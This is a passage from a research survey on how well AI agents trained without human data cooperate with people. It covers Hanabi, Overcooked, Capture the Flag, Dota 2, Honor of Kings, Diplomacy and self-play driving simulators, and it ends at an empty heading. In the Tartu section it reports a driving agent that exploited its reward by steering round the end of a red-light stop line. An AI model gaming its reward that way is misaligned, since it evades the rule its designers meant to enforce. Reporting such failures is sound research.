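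Each of the 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. They didn't know which agent was which, and the researchers varied the order. Participants answered questions after each game and compared the two agents directly at the end. A session took 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

Participants' scores with SmartBot and the other-play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). But participants significantly favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about the quality of the partner, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood better. Only the question about mental workload showed no clear difference. Some participants found the other-play agent less work because they had given up trying to cooperate with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

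Three people scored 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, one short of the maximum, yet all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

Experience explains part of the gap. The 19 participants who rated themselves as more experienced judged the other-play agent much more harshly than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner whose moves they can't interpret. Experts are often the first to use a new system at work, so their dislike could matter more than the average rating.

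The study doesn't show that the two agents are equally good at the game. It had only 29 people, and scores varied widely between games, so it could easily have missed a difference of a point or two. Scores also rose from the first set of games to the second, so people were still learning. The study had no human partners for comparison, so it can't show whether SmartBot was a good teammate or just the better of two poor ones.

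*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI partners in Hanabi. Each of 94 students played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. They then rated how cooperative each partner had seemed, from 1 to 6.

| Partner | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 |
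| Rule-based agent | 3.7 |
| Learned agent | 2.4 |

Students rated the rule-based agent almost as highly as a human partner, though the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021). They didn't know during the games whether their partner was human, but the researchers told them before they gave their ratings. Some may have marked the agent down simply because it was an agent. That might explain the small difference, but it can't explain the much larger gap between the two agents, since students knew that both were artificial.

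The learned agent's low rating should not count against training without human data in general, because this version of Rainbow had learned by playing with Piers, not with a varied population or by any method designed for unfamiliar partners. Attig and colleagues expected it to cope badly with new partners.

People preferred the agent trained with fictitious co-play to the other agents in that method's Overcooked study. People also rated cross-environment agents above an agent that had helped them score more. Studies therefore need to measure preference and score separately.

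### Finding out who caused the failure

A low score could mean that the agent played badly or that the person couldn't make sense of its actions. Fukushima and colleagues separated these possibilities in 2,040 recorded games between people and three rule-based Hanabi agents. Two, Full and Intentional, chose hints based on what the person should do. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without taking this into account.

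People took similar risks with all three agents. Based only on the literal content of the hints, the cards they played had a 38% to 41% chance of failing. Their plays actually failed 14.4% of the time with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer. Outer's hints ruled out more possible cards across the hand, but people understood less from them about what to do. Plays made straight after a hint failed 30.8% of the time with Outer and 7.6% with Full.

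Two participants supplied 53% of the human plays, while the median participant played just two games. A simple average over all plays would mostly reflect those two people's results. Fukushima and colleagues also gave every participant equal weight and compared each person's results across agents. Outer was still clearly the worst partner, but whether Full or Intentional ranked higher depended on the weighting.

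### Slowing the agent to human speed

In Overcooked, an agent may be hard to work with simply because it acts too fast. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) tested this by using the same self-play policy in two studies. In the first, the agent could act on every frame of the game. In the second, it waited between actions for intervals drawn from recorded human play.

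The analysis included 91 people who played with the fast agent, 85 who played with the slowed agent, and 62 all-human pairs. Everyone played 20 rounds with the same partner. The researchers compared the average number of soups delivered by mixed teams with the average for the better of the two unmixed types:

mixed-team deliveries / max(all-human deliveries, all-agent deliveries)

A value above 1 would mean mixed teams did better than both all-human and all-agent teams. The value was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slowed one.

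Part of this apparent, nearly sixfold improvement comes from the comparison. At full speed, two copies of the agent delivered far more soups than two people, so the fast mixed teams had a high standard to meet. Slowing the agent also slowed the all-agent teams, which then did about as well as the all-human pairs. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the speed improved how the partners divided the work, but they don't claim that it raised the mixed teams' total output.

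The division of work did change. People did more of every task than the fast agent, but the slowed agent concentrated on putting onions in the pot while people did more of the plating and delivery. The agent had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did, so human timing was unfamiliar to it in the first study.

Most importantly, mixed teams delivered about a quarter fewer soups than pairs of people, even when the agent moved at human speed (p = 0.04). A study that compared only the fast and slow agents would have reported better teamwork and missed this shortfall. These agents were trained with plain self-play, and repeating the test with one of the stronger methods would show how much of the gap remains.

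### A test protocol

These studies suggest a practical way to test an agent that has trained without human data:

1. **State the claim.** Decide which of the four meanings of "as good as a person" the test should support, and choose the comparison before collecting any results.
2. **Screen with artificial partners.** Train the agent several times and measure cross-play. Then test it with human proxies that played no part in training or tuning. Use the results to drop weak agents, not to claim success with people.
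3. **Recruit the intended users.** Include beginners and experts if both will use the system, and ask about any conventions they already know.
4. **Include a human partner.** Pair each person with the agent, a competing agent and an unfamiliar person, in random order. Use the same interface and comparable tasks. Make the agent act at human speed unless speed is part of what it offers, and reveal who the partners were only after the ratings.
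5. **Separate the first game from later ones.** The first game measures cooperation with a stranger. Later games show how quickly the pair improves, and recorded actions can show which partner changed.
6. **Report more than the average score.** Give the median, the share of games lost and the scoring rule. Report ratings and guesses about the partner's identity separately.
7. **Analyse people, not just games.** Give each participant equal weight and decide in advance which games to exclude. This decision can change the conclusion, as it did for Carroll and colleagues.
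8. **Set a margin for "as good as".** For each person, subtract the score with a human partner from the score with the agent. If a shortfall of up to 2 points is acceptable, the whole 95% confidence interval for the average difference should lie above −2. A difference that is merely not significant doesn't show that the partners are equally good.

The last step usually needs more people than these studies recruited. In the human Hanabi games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, scores had a standard deviation of 9.6 points when lost games counted as zero. If a person's scores with two partners vary independently by that much, their difference has a standard deviation of 9.6 × √2, or about 13.6. A 95% confidence interval of ±2 points for the mean difference then requires (1.96 × 13.6 / 2)², or about 177 people, each playing one game per partner. Three games with each partner would reduce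 this to about 59 people if the games were independent, but the later games would no longer be first meetings.

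## Evidence from large team games

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues objected that methods without human data had not proved themselves in large collaborative settings. Most of the evidence for those methods at the time came from small two-player games. Large team games are harder partly because an agent has to fit in with every teammate, and a team of five contains ten pairs of players who can misunderstand each other. The games also last longer. An Overcooked game has 400 steps, while an agent playing the video game Dota 2 takes about 20,000. Players have to agree, often by signalling, on where to go next and who should go, and their opponents take advantage of any confusion.

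Opponents also make the results harder to interpret, because a very skilled agent can win without coordinating well. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this explained the early successes of mixed human and AI teams. Researchers have tested agents with people in these four games:

| Game | Players | Human data in training | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | two teams of two | none | teammates and opponents, matched at random |
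| Dota 2 | two teams of five | none | two people and three agents on each team in an exhibition match |
| Honor of Kings | two teams of five | signals sent by players | varying numbers of teammates |
| Diplomacy | seven rivals who can help each other | none for one agent, recorded games for its successor | the six other players |

### Capture the Flag

Capture the Flag is a mode of the first-person video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it home. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base and make them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

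In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together without any recordings of people. Each agent saw the pixels on its own screen and the points it had earned. In every training game, two agents played against two others of similar skill on a randomly chosen map. The agents therefore had varied partners and tasks, which Overcooked researchers later studied as separate remedies. The population may not have stayed very varied, because weaker agents regularly copied stronger ones.

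Forty people who had played first-person games before then took part in a tournament. Each person played seven games, with teammates and opponents drawn at random from the other people and two kinds of agent. Players weren't told which kinds of agent they were playing with, and they couldn't talk to each other. Some teams had two people and no agents, for comparison.

In *Capture the Flag*, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. No pair of people beat a pair of the best agents, but teams of one person and one agent did so about 5% of the time. In a survey, participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019).

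### Whether skill explains the result

Jaderberg and colleagues interpret the 5% figure as a sign that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. But individual skill could explain it just as well. Their rating system gives each player a number and treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' numbers. The probability that a team wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the team's total rating minus its opponents' total. Nothing in this formula represents how well two players work together.

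Let *a* be an agent's rating and *h* a person's. When a mixed pair plays two agents, the difference in team ratings is D = (a + h) − 2a = h − a. When two people play two agents, D = 2h − 2a, twice the disadvantage. If the mixed pair has a 5% chance of winning, its odds are 1 to 19. Doubling the disadvantage squares the odds to 1 to 361, or a chance of about 0.3%, so we would probably see no wins by two people in a tournament of this size. The results are therefore what we would expect if the agent had simply replaced a weaker player.

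Because two agents lead two people by 16 flags, a mixed pair could also coordinate poorly and still beat two people. Suppose each agent contributes half of that lead, so that replacing one person with an agent adds 8 flags. A mixed pair could lose 5 of those flags by getting in each other's way and still win by 3. To measure coordination, researchers would have to compare the mixed pair's result with the midpoint between the all-agent and all-human results. A mixed pair that falls below the midpoint has done worse than its members' separate contributions would predict.

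Jaderberg and colleagues tested one kind of skill, the agents' speed and aim. The agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, while people took 559. When the researchers cancelled some of the agents' successful tags to lower their accuracy to a human level, the agents still won more often than people. For their 2019 follow-up, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, and strong human players won 21% of games against them. The delayed agents made about as many tags as people did but captured and recovered more flags.

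Fast reactions therefore can't be the whole explanation. But finding a good route and remembering the flag's location are also individual skills, so these tests don't show that the agents coordinated well with people.

Another test removed the opponents, so two agents only had to fetch flags from an unfamiliar maze. The full agents fetched 37 flags per game. Agents trained by self-play, with the game's standard points as their reward, fetched 9. Population training with the same points raised this to 14, and the rest of the improvement came from letting the agents develop their own rewards and from a better memory design. This shows that the agents could share out work without opponents. However, each agent's partner was a copy of itself, the easiest partner to coordinate with.

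The clearest evidence that coordination can make up for weaker skill comes from two professional game testers who could talk to each other while playing against two agents. On a fixed map, they were winning consistently after six hours. They had mapped the agents' preferred routes and planned captures that avoided those routes. When the map changed every game, they couldn't find a reliable strategy and won 25% of the time. That was still far better than people in the tournament did without talking, but the testers had also practiced for many hours.

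### OpenAI Five with human teammates

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base, with each player controlling one character. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's team of agents for this game, learned by self-play over ten months. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the current version played against itself in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. The older versions served only as opponents, so the agents never practised with weaker or unfamiliar teammates, as they would have in fictitious co-play.

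The agents relied on human knowledge, although they used no recordings of people. The designers wrote a detailed reward based on their experience of the game and used fixed rules for some choices, such as the order in which heroes bought items.

OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It then played 7,257 competitive games against the public and won 99.4% of them. The 7,215 wins that Berner and colleagues report include 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

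These victories don't show that the agents can cooperate with people. Identical copies of one policy, π, controlled all five heroes, and each copy received almost the same information. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore treat Dota 2 as equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game, in which each team counts as one player. In such a game, self-play can in principle produce a team policy that performs well against any opponent. But a guarantee for the team (π, π, π, π, π) doesn't apply to (π, π, π, h, h), in which people control two of the heroes.

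*OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (OpenAI, 2019) describes an exhibition match in which two people played on each team and agents controlled the other heroes. The developers had expected cooperation to need special training and were surprised by how well it worked. Testers said they felt supported by the agents, learned from them and enjoyed playing with them. One player, Sheever, recalled that an agent had sacrificed its own hero to help.

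This evidence is encouraging but weak. Both teams had the same mix of people and agents, so the match didn't test whether a mixed team would beat five people. The testers' comments weren't compared with comments about human teammates, and people may enjoy playing alongside anyone much better than they are. OpenAI also let the public play with the agents. Its final figures, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), list 35,466 cooperative games, nearly five times the number of competitive ones. They include wins and losses only for the competitive games, so they indicate how popular the cooperative mode was, but not how well the teams did.

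### Honor of Kings

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent had less encouraging results with Honor of Kings, a game of the same type as Dota 2. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that the best existing agents controlled their heroes better than the top 1% of players but performed poorly with human teammates. They say this was because the agents' plans for the team were very different from human plans, and because people and agents had no way to tell each other their intentions.

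This is direct evidence that individual skill isn't always enough. The problem may be clearer in Honor of Kings than in Capture the Flag because a team of five has several worthwhile things to do at once. Killing a dragon may take three players, and a teammate who picks another target can spoil the plan, however well they fight.

Gao and colleagues judged that the obvious remedy, building a varied population to train with, would take too much computing power for such a large game. Instead, they built agents that use the game's own signals, which players send by dragging a button onto a small map. The system converts each signal into a command that specifies a location (one of 144 areas of the map), something to do there, and a time limit. The limit is usually 20 seconds, because people complete about 80% of their plans in that time.

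The researchers trained the agents in three stages:

1. **Propose a plan.** A network learned from human signals to predict which command a person would send in each situation.
2. **Carry it out.** A second network learned by self-play to follow commands while still trying to win. It received a bonus for moving closer to the chosen location, equal to its distance before each step minus its distance afterwards.
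3. **Choose between plans.** A third network learned by self-play, in games where copies of the agent sent each other commands. It learned to pick the command with the greatest long-term value.

To estimate that value, the third stage scores each command as

reward on the way + β × reward after arriving

with β greater than 1, since a trip to the dragon is pointless if the team doesn't kill it. The choice depends on where each player is. If two people near the dragon call for help, a nearby agent should join them, while an agent on the far side of the map may do better to stay and clear enemy units. Gao and colleagues warn that agents that followed human commands at random could lose the game. Even when an agent accepts a person's command, it takes only the location from it, and decides for itself what to do there.

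Only the first stage uses human data, from which the agents learn what people tend to signal. Through self-play, they learn how to fight and which plans to follow.

Gao and colleagues report that the finished agents collaborated reasonably well with people of different skill levels and in teams with different numbers of people. This is a weaker claim than saying the agents were as good as human teammates. The result also doesn't support training without human data, because the agents learned their proposals from human signals.

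People may want more from a teammate than help with winning. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, a 2024 paper on the same game, uses a survey of players to list several goals that people pursue during a game. It proposes designing agents around the benefit to the person, and suggests that agents can help by sharing resources, protecting their teammates and arriving in time to support them. This is a problem for any method that trains only on the game's score, because an agent that takes every resource for itself might improve the team's chance of winning but spoil the game for its teammates.

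### Why more players change what self-play guarantees

In Diplomacy, players need to cooperate because there are seven of them. They compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if its order exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version, which these studies used, players can't send messages, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

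In two-player zero-sum games, policies from separate training runs are automatically compatible. Suppose a policy from the first run guarantees player 1 an average of at least *v* against any opponent, and a policy from the second run guarantees player 2 an average of at least −*v*. The second guarantee means player 1 can average no more than *v*, so player 1 averages exactly *v* when the two policies play each other.

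This argument fails with three players, even if their scores still add up to zero. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem each secretly name one of the other two. If two of them name each other, they win half a point each and the third loses one point. Otherwise, nobody scores. In one training run, Ann and Bob may learn to name each other. In another, Bob and Cem may do so. If Ann from the first run plays with Bob and Cem from the second, she loses one point every time, whoever she names. No policy can guarantee her more than −1, so her score depends on the convention the others have learned.

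Having more players doesn't always make self-play fail. Bakhtin and colleagues note that it has also succeeded in six-player poker, where players have little reason to help each other. It is more likely to fail in games like Diplomacy, in which players gain by forming alliances and have to agree on which ones to form.

### Diplomacy agents trained from scratch

Early learning agents for Diplomacy started from human games. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to imitate the play in more than 150,000 human games, then continued training it by self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the self-play version did better among other self-play agents but worse among agents that imitated people. Self-play had made the agent stronger but moved it away from human conventions.

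In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without using any human games. On each turn, DORA considers a limited set of promising moves for every player and looks for a combination in which no player would gain by changing only their own move. It learns from these searches as it plays against itself. Because a turn can offer more than 10²⁰ possible moves, DORA also makes small changes to good moves to find better ones.

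The first test used a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall average was 78%, where evenly matched players would each average 50%.

They then trained an agent with the same method for the full game and had it play in games with other agents. A player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares, so seven equally good players average 14.3%. In the table, SearchBot learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The "human-based self-play agent" also began with human games, and its training games kept using moves suggested by the original model of human play.

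| One player | Six copies of | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-based self-play agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-based self-play agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA does slightly worse than average among agents with human-like habits, but those agents do far worse in a group of DORAs. Even a DORA from another training run does badly there. If DORA were just a weak player, SearchBot should have scored well against six copies of it. These results fit the example with Ann, Bob and Cem, in which each group forms alliances in its own way and an outsider loses.

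The two-player and seven-player results together are the best evidence that skill and coordination are different. Agents trained in much the same way beat top players in the two-player version, which requires no cooperation, but performed below average in the seven-player version, which requires it.

### The tournament with people

The seven-player results came from games between agents. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues organised 200 games with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The people knew one player was an agent but not which one, so they couldn't gang up on it.

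DORA was tested alongside three agents that used human data. BRBot was trained as a best response to a clone of human play. The other two were versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, which learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Each of the four agents played 50 games.

| Agent | Human data | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | yes | 27% | 1 |
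| Diplodocus-Low | yes | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | yes | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | no | 13% | 32 |

The ranks cover everyone who played at least five games, including the agents, and account for the strength of the opposition. The scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, which are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. However, the 14-point gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High is 2.8 times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

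DORA's result was mediocre. It scored 13%, while its six human opponents averaged 14.5%, so it did about as well as they did. Comparing it with their average is fairer than comparing it with the winners, since the field included beginners. Still, the result is a large drop for a method that had beaten top players in one-on-one games. The study included no games with seven people, so it measures how an agent does among people but not whether replacing a person with an agent changes the game for everyone else.

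Three expert players then reviewed games from all four agents without knowing which was which. They criticised how DORA dealt with other players. It attacked too many neighbours at once, often gave potential allies useless support, and didn't seem to expect people to take revenge even when another move would have served them better. But the experts also found ordinary tactical mistakes, and one noted that DORA blundered even when working alone. Incompatible conventions are therefore probably not the only reason for its low score.

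All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they most wanted to cooperate with. Two chose Diplodocus-Low, and one of those two least wanted to work with Diplodocus-High because it seemed to play only for itself. The third chose Diplodocus-High and considered Diplodocus-Low very weak. These differences are not surprising, since each expert had only seven games per agent and a different set of games.

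Starting from human data was not enough to produce a good partner. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested an agent that began as a clone of human play but then trained by self-play without a penalty for departing from it. In games among a varied group of artificial players, this agent's average score was 15%, close to DORA's 13%, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. All four had the same network design. The agents trained without the penalty also became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. An agent can evidently lose human conventions during self-play if nothing rewards it for keeping them.

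These results count strongly against plain self-play in Diplomacy, but less strongly against training without human data in general, because DORA trained only with itself and the tournament included no agent trained with a varied pool of partners. Building such a pool would be difficult, since the partners would need to differ in how they form alliances as well as in how they move their units. If an agent trained this way scored close to Diplodocus in the same kind of tournament, that result would answer Bakhtin and colleagues' objection far better than another win in Overcooked.

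## Evidence from driving in traffic

Road traffic involves far more players than Diplomacy, and they have much less time to agree. Drivers meet strangers all day and often have only seconds to settle who goes first. Driving is the largest real-world coordination problem on which researchers have tried self-play without human driving data.

Traffic is a mixed-motive game, as Chang, Wu and colleagues note in *SHRED* (2026). Suppose two cars approach a junction where their paths cross. Each cell gives the agent's score first and the other driver's second:

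| | Other driver goes | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Agent waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver would like to go first, but would rather go second than crash or sit at the junction. If the agent thinks a stranger is equally likely to go or wait, going is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4 on average, while waiting is worth 0.5, so the agent should wait. But a stranger who reasons the same way will also wait, and neither will move. Drivers avoid this with conventions about who goes first, some of which are law.

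### How Gigaflow works

The best-known attempt to learn driving through self-play uses Gigaflow, a simulator from researchers at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driving policy from scratch.

Gigaflow runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. They start at random places on one of eight synthetic maps and have to reach random destinations. The program stretches, skews and mirrors the maps to make 128 versions. The researchers scripted no traffic situations and used no recordings of human driving.

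A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported rate of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000.

A single policy controls all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. It sees the nearby road, the traffic lights and the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 20 other road users, but not where they are going. It has no memory, so it can respond to what another driver is doing now but can't learn that driver's habits.

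The variety comes from random settings. At the start of each episode, the program gives every agent its own size, handling and reward weights. The total reward is

R = R_goal + R_collision + R_off-road + R_comfort + R_lane + R_velocity + R_reverse + R_stop-line + R_timestep

These are the main terms, where α is a weight that differs between agents and v is speed in metres per second:

| Term | Reward or penalty | Range of α |
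|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for reaching each point on the route | none |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1v) | 0 to 3 |
| Off-road | −α for leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Stop line | −α for crossing on a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | −α for each limit on acceleration or jolting exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane | small rewards for following the lane, penalties for driving against it | several small weights |

An agent with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point if it crashes at 10 metres per second, the same amount it gains by reaching a point on its route. An agent with a weight of 3 loses 4 points for the same crash, so it has much more reason to be careful. Each agent knows its own weights but not the other agents', so it has to cope with both reckless and timid drivers. The program also causes up to 5% of agents to lose sight of other vehicles occasionally, and up to 10% to brake sharply for no reason.

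This is similar to training with a pool of partners that have biased rewards, except that one network plays all the partners. It shares the weakness that the designers decide which kinds of driver exist. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose the terms and ranges of their reward by hand, though they call it minimalistic. They also kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training so that impatient agents would have little reason to run them.

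### What the scores measure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three driving benchmarks without further training:

| Benchmark | Other cars | Best competitor | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes | Rule-based, with staged hazards | 90 | 93 |
| nuPlan | Intelligent Driver Model, following the lane centre | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | Intelligent Driver Model, following recorded human paths | at most 94.3 | 99.2 |

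The Intelligent Driver Model is a formula that accelerates a car towards its preferred speed and slows it as it approaches the vehicle in front. In the tests based on real recordings, this formula controls the other cars' speeds, while the recordings supply their starting positions and, in Waymax, their paths. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe these tests as driving among human drivers, but none of these cars can negotiate at a junction as a person would.

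The results show very good basic driving. Waymax has no overall score, so the researchers created one by combining distance driven with the rates of collisions and off-road driving. Their agent collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed all the collisions and judged that the agent could have avoided only five.

The nuPlan score is weaker evidence of coordination. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple planner that can't change lanes scores 92.1 on the same benchmark. The planner follows its lane at one of 15 target speeds and checks for collisions.

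Gigaflow's policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, meaning collisions or leaving the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention that US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But every driver in the Gigaflow test was a copy of the same policy, and the researchers set all of them to drive safely. They also reduced the random disturbances used in training and made each vehicle look slightly larger to other drivers. The figure is therefore a self-play score, like those on the diagonal of a cross-play table. The copies drive extremely well with each other, but the figure doesn't measure how often the agent would crash among people.

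### Replacing the copies with other drivers

Distelzweig and colleagues trained self-play agents for up to 100 billion steps, then tested them among other kinds of traffic. The agents almost never caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves. They caused at least ten times as many among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and longer training did not eliminate the difference.

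Those agents had fixed reward weights. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same 1,000 difficult traffic scenes to test an agent trained with randomised weights, as in Gigaflow, and an improved version of that agent. A run scores 0 if the agent misses its destination, leaves the road or causes a collision. Otherwise, it scores up to 100, depending on comfort and lane-keeping.

| Other cars | Fixed weights | Randomised weights | Randomised weights, improved version |
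|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 59.5 | 60.6 | 70.2 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 46.7 | 49.0 | 59.7 |
| Clone of human driving | 48.5 | 59.0 | 65.5 |
| Replayed human drivers | 38.8 | 55.7 | 63.5 |

In the first row, the traffic consists of copies of the agent being tested, except in the last column, where it consists of copies of the agent before its improvement.

Randomised weights seem to help an agent a lot in human-like traffic. The agent trained with them scored 1.6 points less among models cloned from human driving than among its own copies, while the fixed-weight agent scored 11 points less. The two agents also had different reward terms, so the weights may not explain the whole difference. When the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars, both agents scored over 11 points less than among their own copies.

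The agent with randomised weights failed mainly by hesitating. Across eight kinds of traffic, it ran out of time in 23% of runs and caused a collision in 4%. Given the junction example, we would expect this from a cautious driver who doesn't know what the others will do.

Wei and colleagues reduced the problem without human data. When the agent failed, their program returned to an earlier moment and tried again with five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It kept a successful attempt only if no other vehicle crashed or left the road as a result and the attempt worked again with different random choices. The agent then learned to copy these successes in its usual style. This fixed 46% of the runs that had timed out, while the same amount of extra self-play fixed 5%.

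Simply setting the original agent to drive aggressively also raised its score, from 58.5 to 69.9, but the share of runs in which it caused a collision rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. At the same aggressive setting, the improved agent scored 73.6 and caused collisions in only 1.9% of runs. It had evidently learned something about when to be assertive, though only from artificial drivers.

### An attempt for a real city

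Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to build a similar system that they could eventually use on their own streets (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*). They trained two agents on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. On the CARLA test routes, the agents had driving scores of 30 and 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

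Each Tartu agent had about 600,000 parameters, roughly a tenth as many as Gigaflow's networks. Size may not be the main problem, though, because the researchers saw little benefit from larger networks in early experiments. The agents also had much less practice, with 630 and 57 years of driving compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, which the Tartu agents had never seen.

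CARLA multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, so an agent can score low without crashing constantly. The better of the two agents completed 84% of its routes and hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's agent, but it lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules. It also sometimes pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car and stopped. The other car stopped too, and neither gave way. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their agents relied too heavily on other drivers to cooperate.

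They then tested that agent on specific rules in their simulated Tartu:

| Rule | What training provided | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | Routes built from legal lane connections | Succeeded in 127 of 128 cases |
| Give way at a stop line | The line on the map, but no reward for obeying it | The car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases |
| Stop for a waiting pedestrian | A penalty for hitting anyone, but no reward for stopping | Stopped in 39% of cases |
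| Stop at a red light | A penalty for crossing the line on red | Sometimes used the oncoming lane to avoid the line |

In the stop-line test, two copies of the agent approached a junction or roundabout at speeds that would have made them collide. The car on the side road had a stop line and should have given way. None of the 63 pairs collided, so the copies could settle who went first. But the stop lines had almost no effect on this, since hiding them from the agent changed the outcome in only one of the 63 cases.

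The reward penalises collisions, which two cars can avoid whichever goes first. In self-play, the agents learned a convention for who goes first that ignored the road sign. A person on the main road expects the side-road car to wait. If the agent pulls out as it would with a copy of itself, the person has to brake, and the agent may collide with people even though it had no collisions in simulation.

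When a pedestrian was already crossing, the agent stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind them in 71% and drove in front of them in 15%. All of these can avoid a collision, but people expect drivers to do more than narrowly miss pedestrians. During training, pedestrians followed fixed paths regardless of what the cars did, so the agent could not learn that stopping encourages a waiting person to cross.

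The red-light result shows that an agent can still break a rule that is included in its reward. The penalty applied to crossing a line across the lane entering the junction, and the agent learned to drive round the end of that line. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed in CARLA. Most of the others probably occurred because CARLA defines a violation differently from the agent's reward. CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

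Designers can close that loophole by also penalising the agent for driving through the junction on red. Failing to give way is harder to penalise, because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car gave way at a line. They suggest learning such behaviour from people, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) do in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Sisask and colleagues tested self-play with rewards that left a rule out, so their results don't show that it would fail to learn the rule from a suitable reward.

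### Training with pedestrians and cyclists

In SHRED, Chang and colleagues made pedestrians and cyclists more realistic than in Gigaflow, where they move according to the same equations as cars and differ only in size and settings. SHRED gives each type of road user its own way of moving, its own rewards and its own part of the network. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians learn together, so a pedestrian can respond to a car that slows down.

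The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how human simulated traffic looks. It simulates each recorded scene 32 times and estimates how likely the real road users' behaviour would be in the simulation. On the 2023 version, SHRED scored 0.631, compared with 0.619 for Gigaflow. SHRED scored only 0.604 when all road users had the same rewards and equations.

On the 2024 version, SHRED scored 0.721. The method in *SPACeR* (2025), which keeps self-play close to a model of human driving, scored 0.717, and a model that directly imitates people scored 0.752. Agents trained without demonstrations can therefore look about as human in traffic as some agents trained with them. But the test measures resemblance to recordings, and an agent can resemble people on average and still misjudge who should go first.

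InterPlan, a benchmark with jaywalking pedestrians, roadworks and blocked lanes, gives a result more relevant to coordination. On its official set of 80 scenes, SHRED's car scored 67.5, the best competitor scored 63.7, and a car trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the lead over the car trained with scripted pedestrians shrank from 13 points to 3.5, so SHRED's training seems to help most where cars have to deal closely with others. This supports the idea that practice partners should react to the agent, but the other cars in InterPlan follow a formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, and are not driven by people.

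### Driving from camera images

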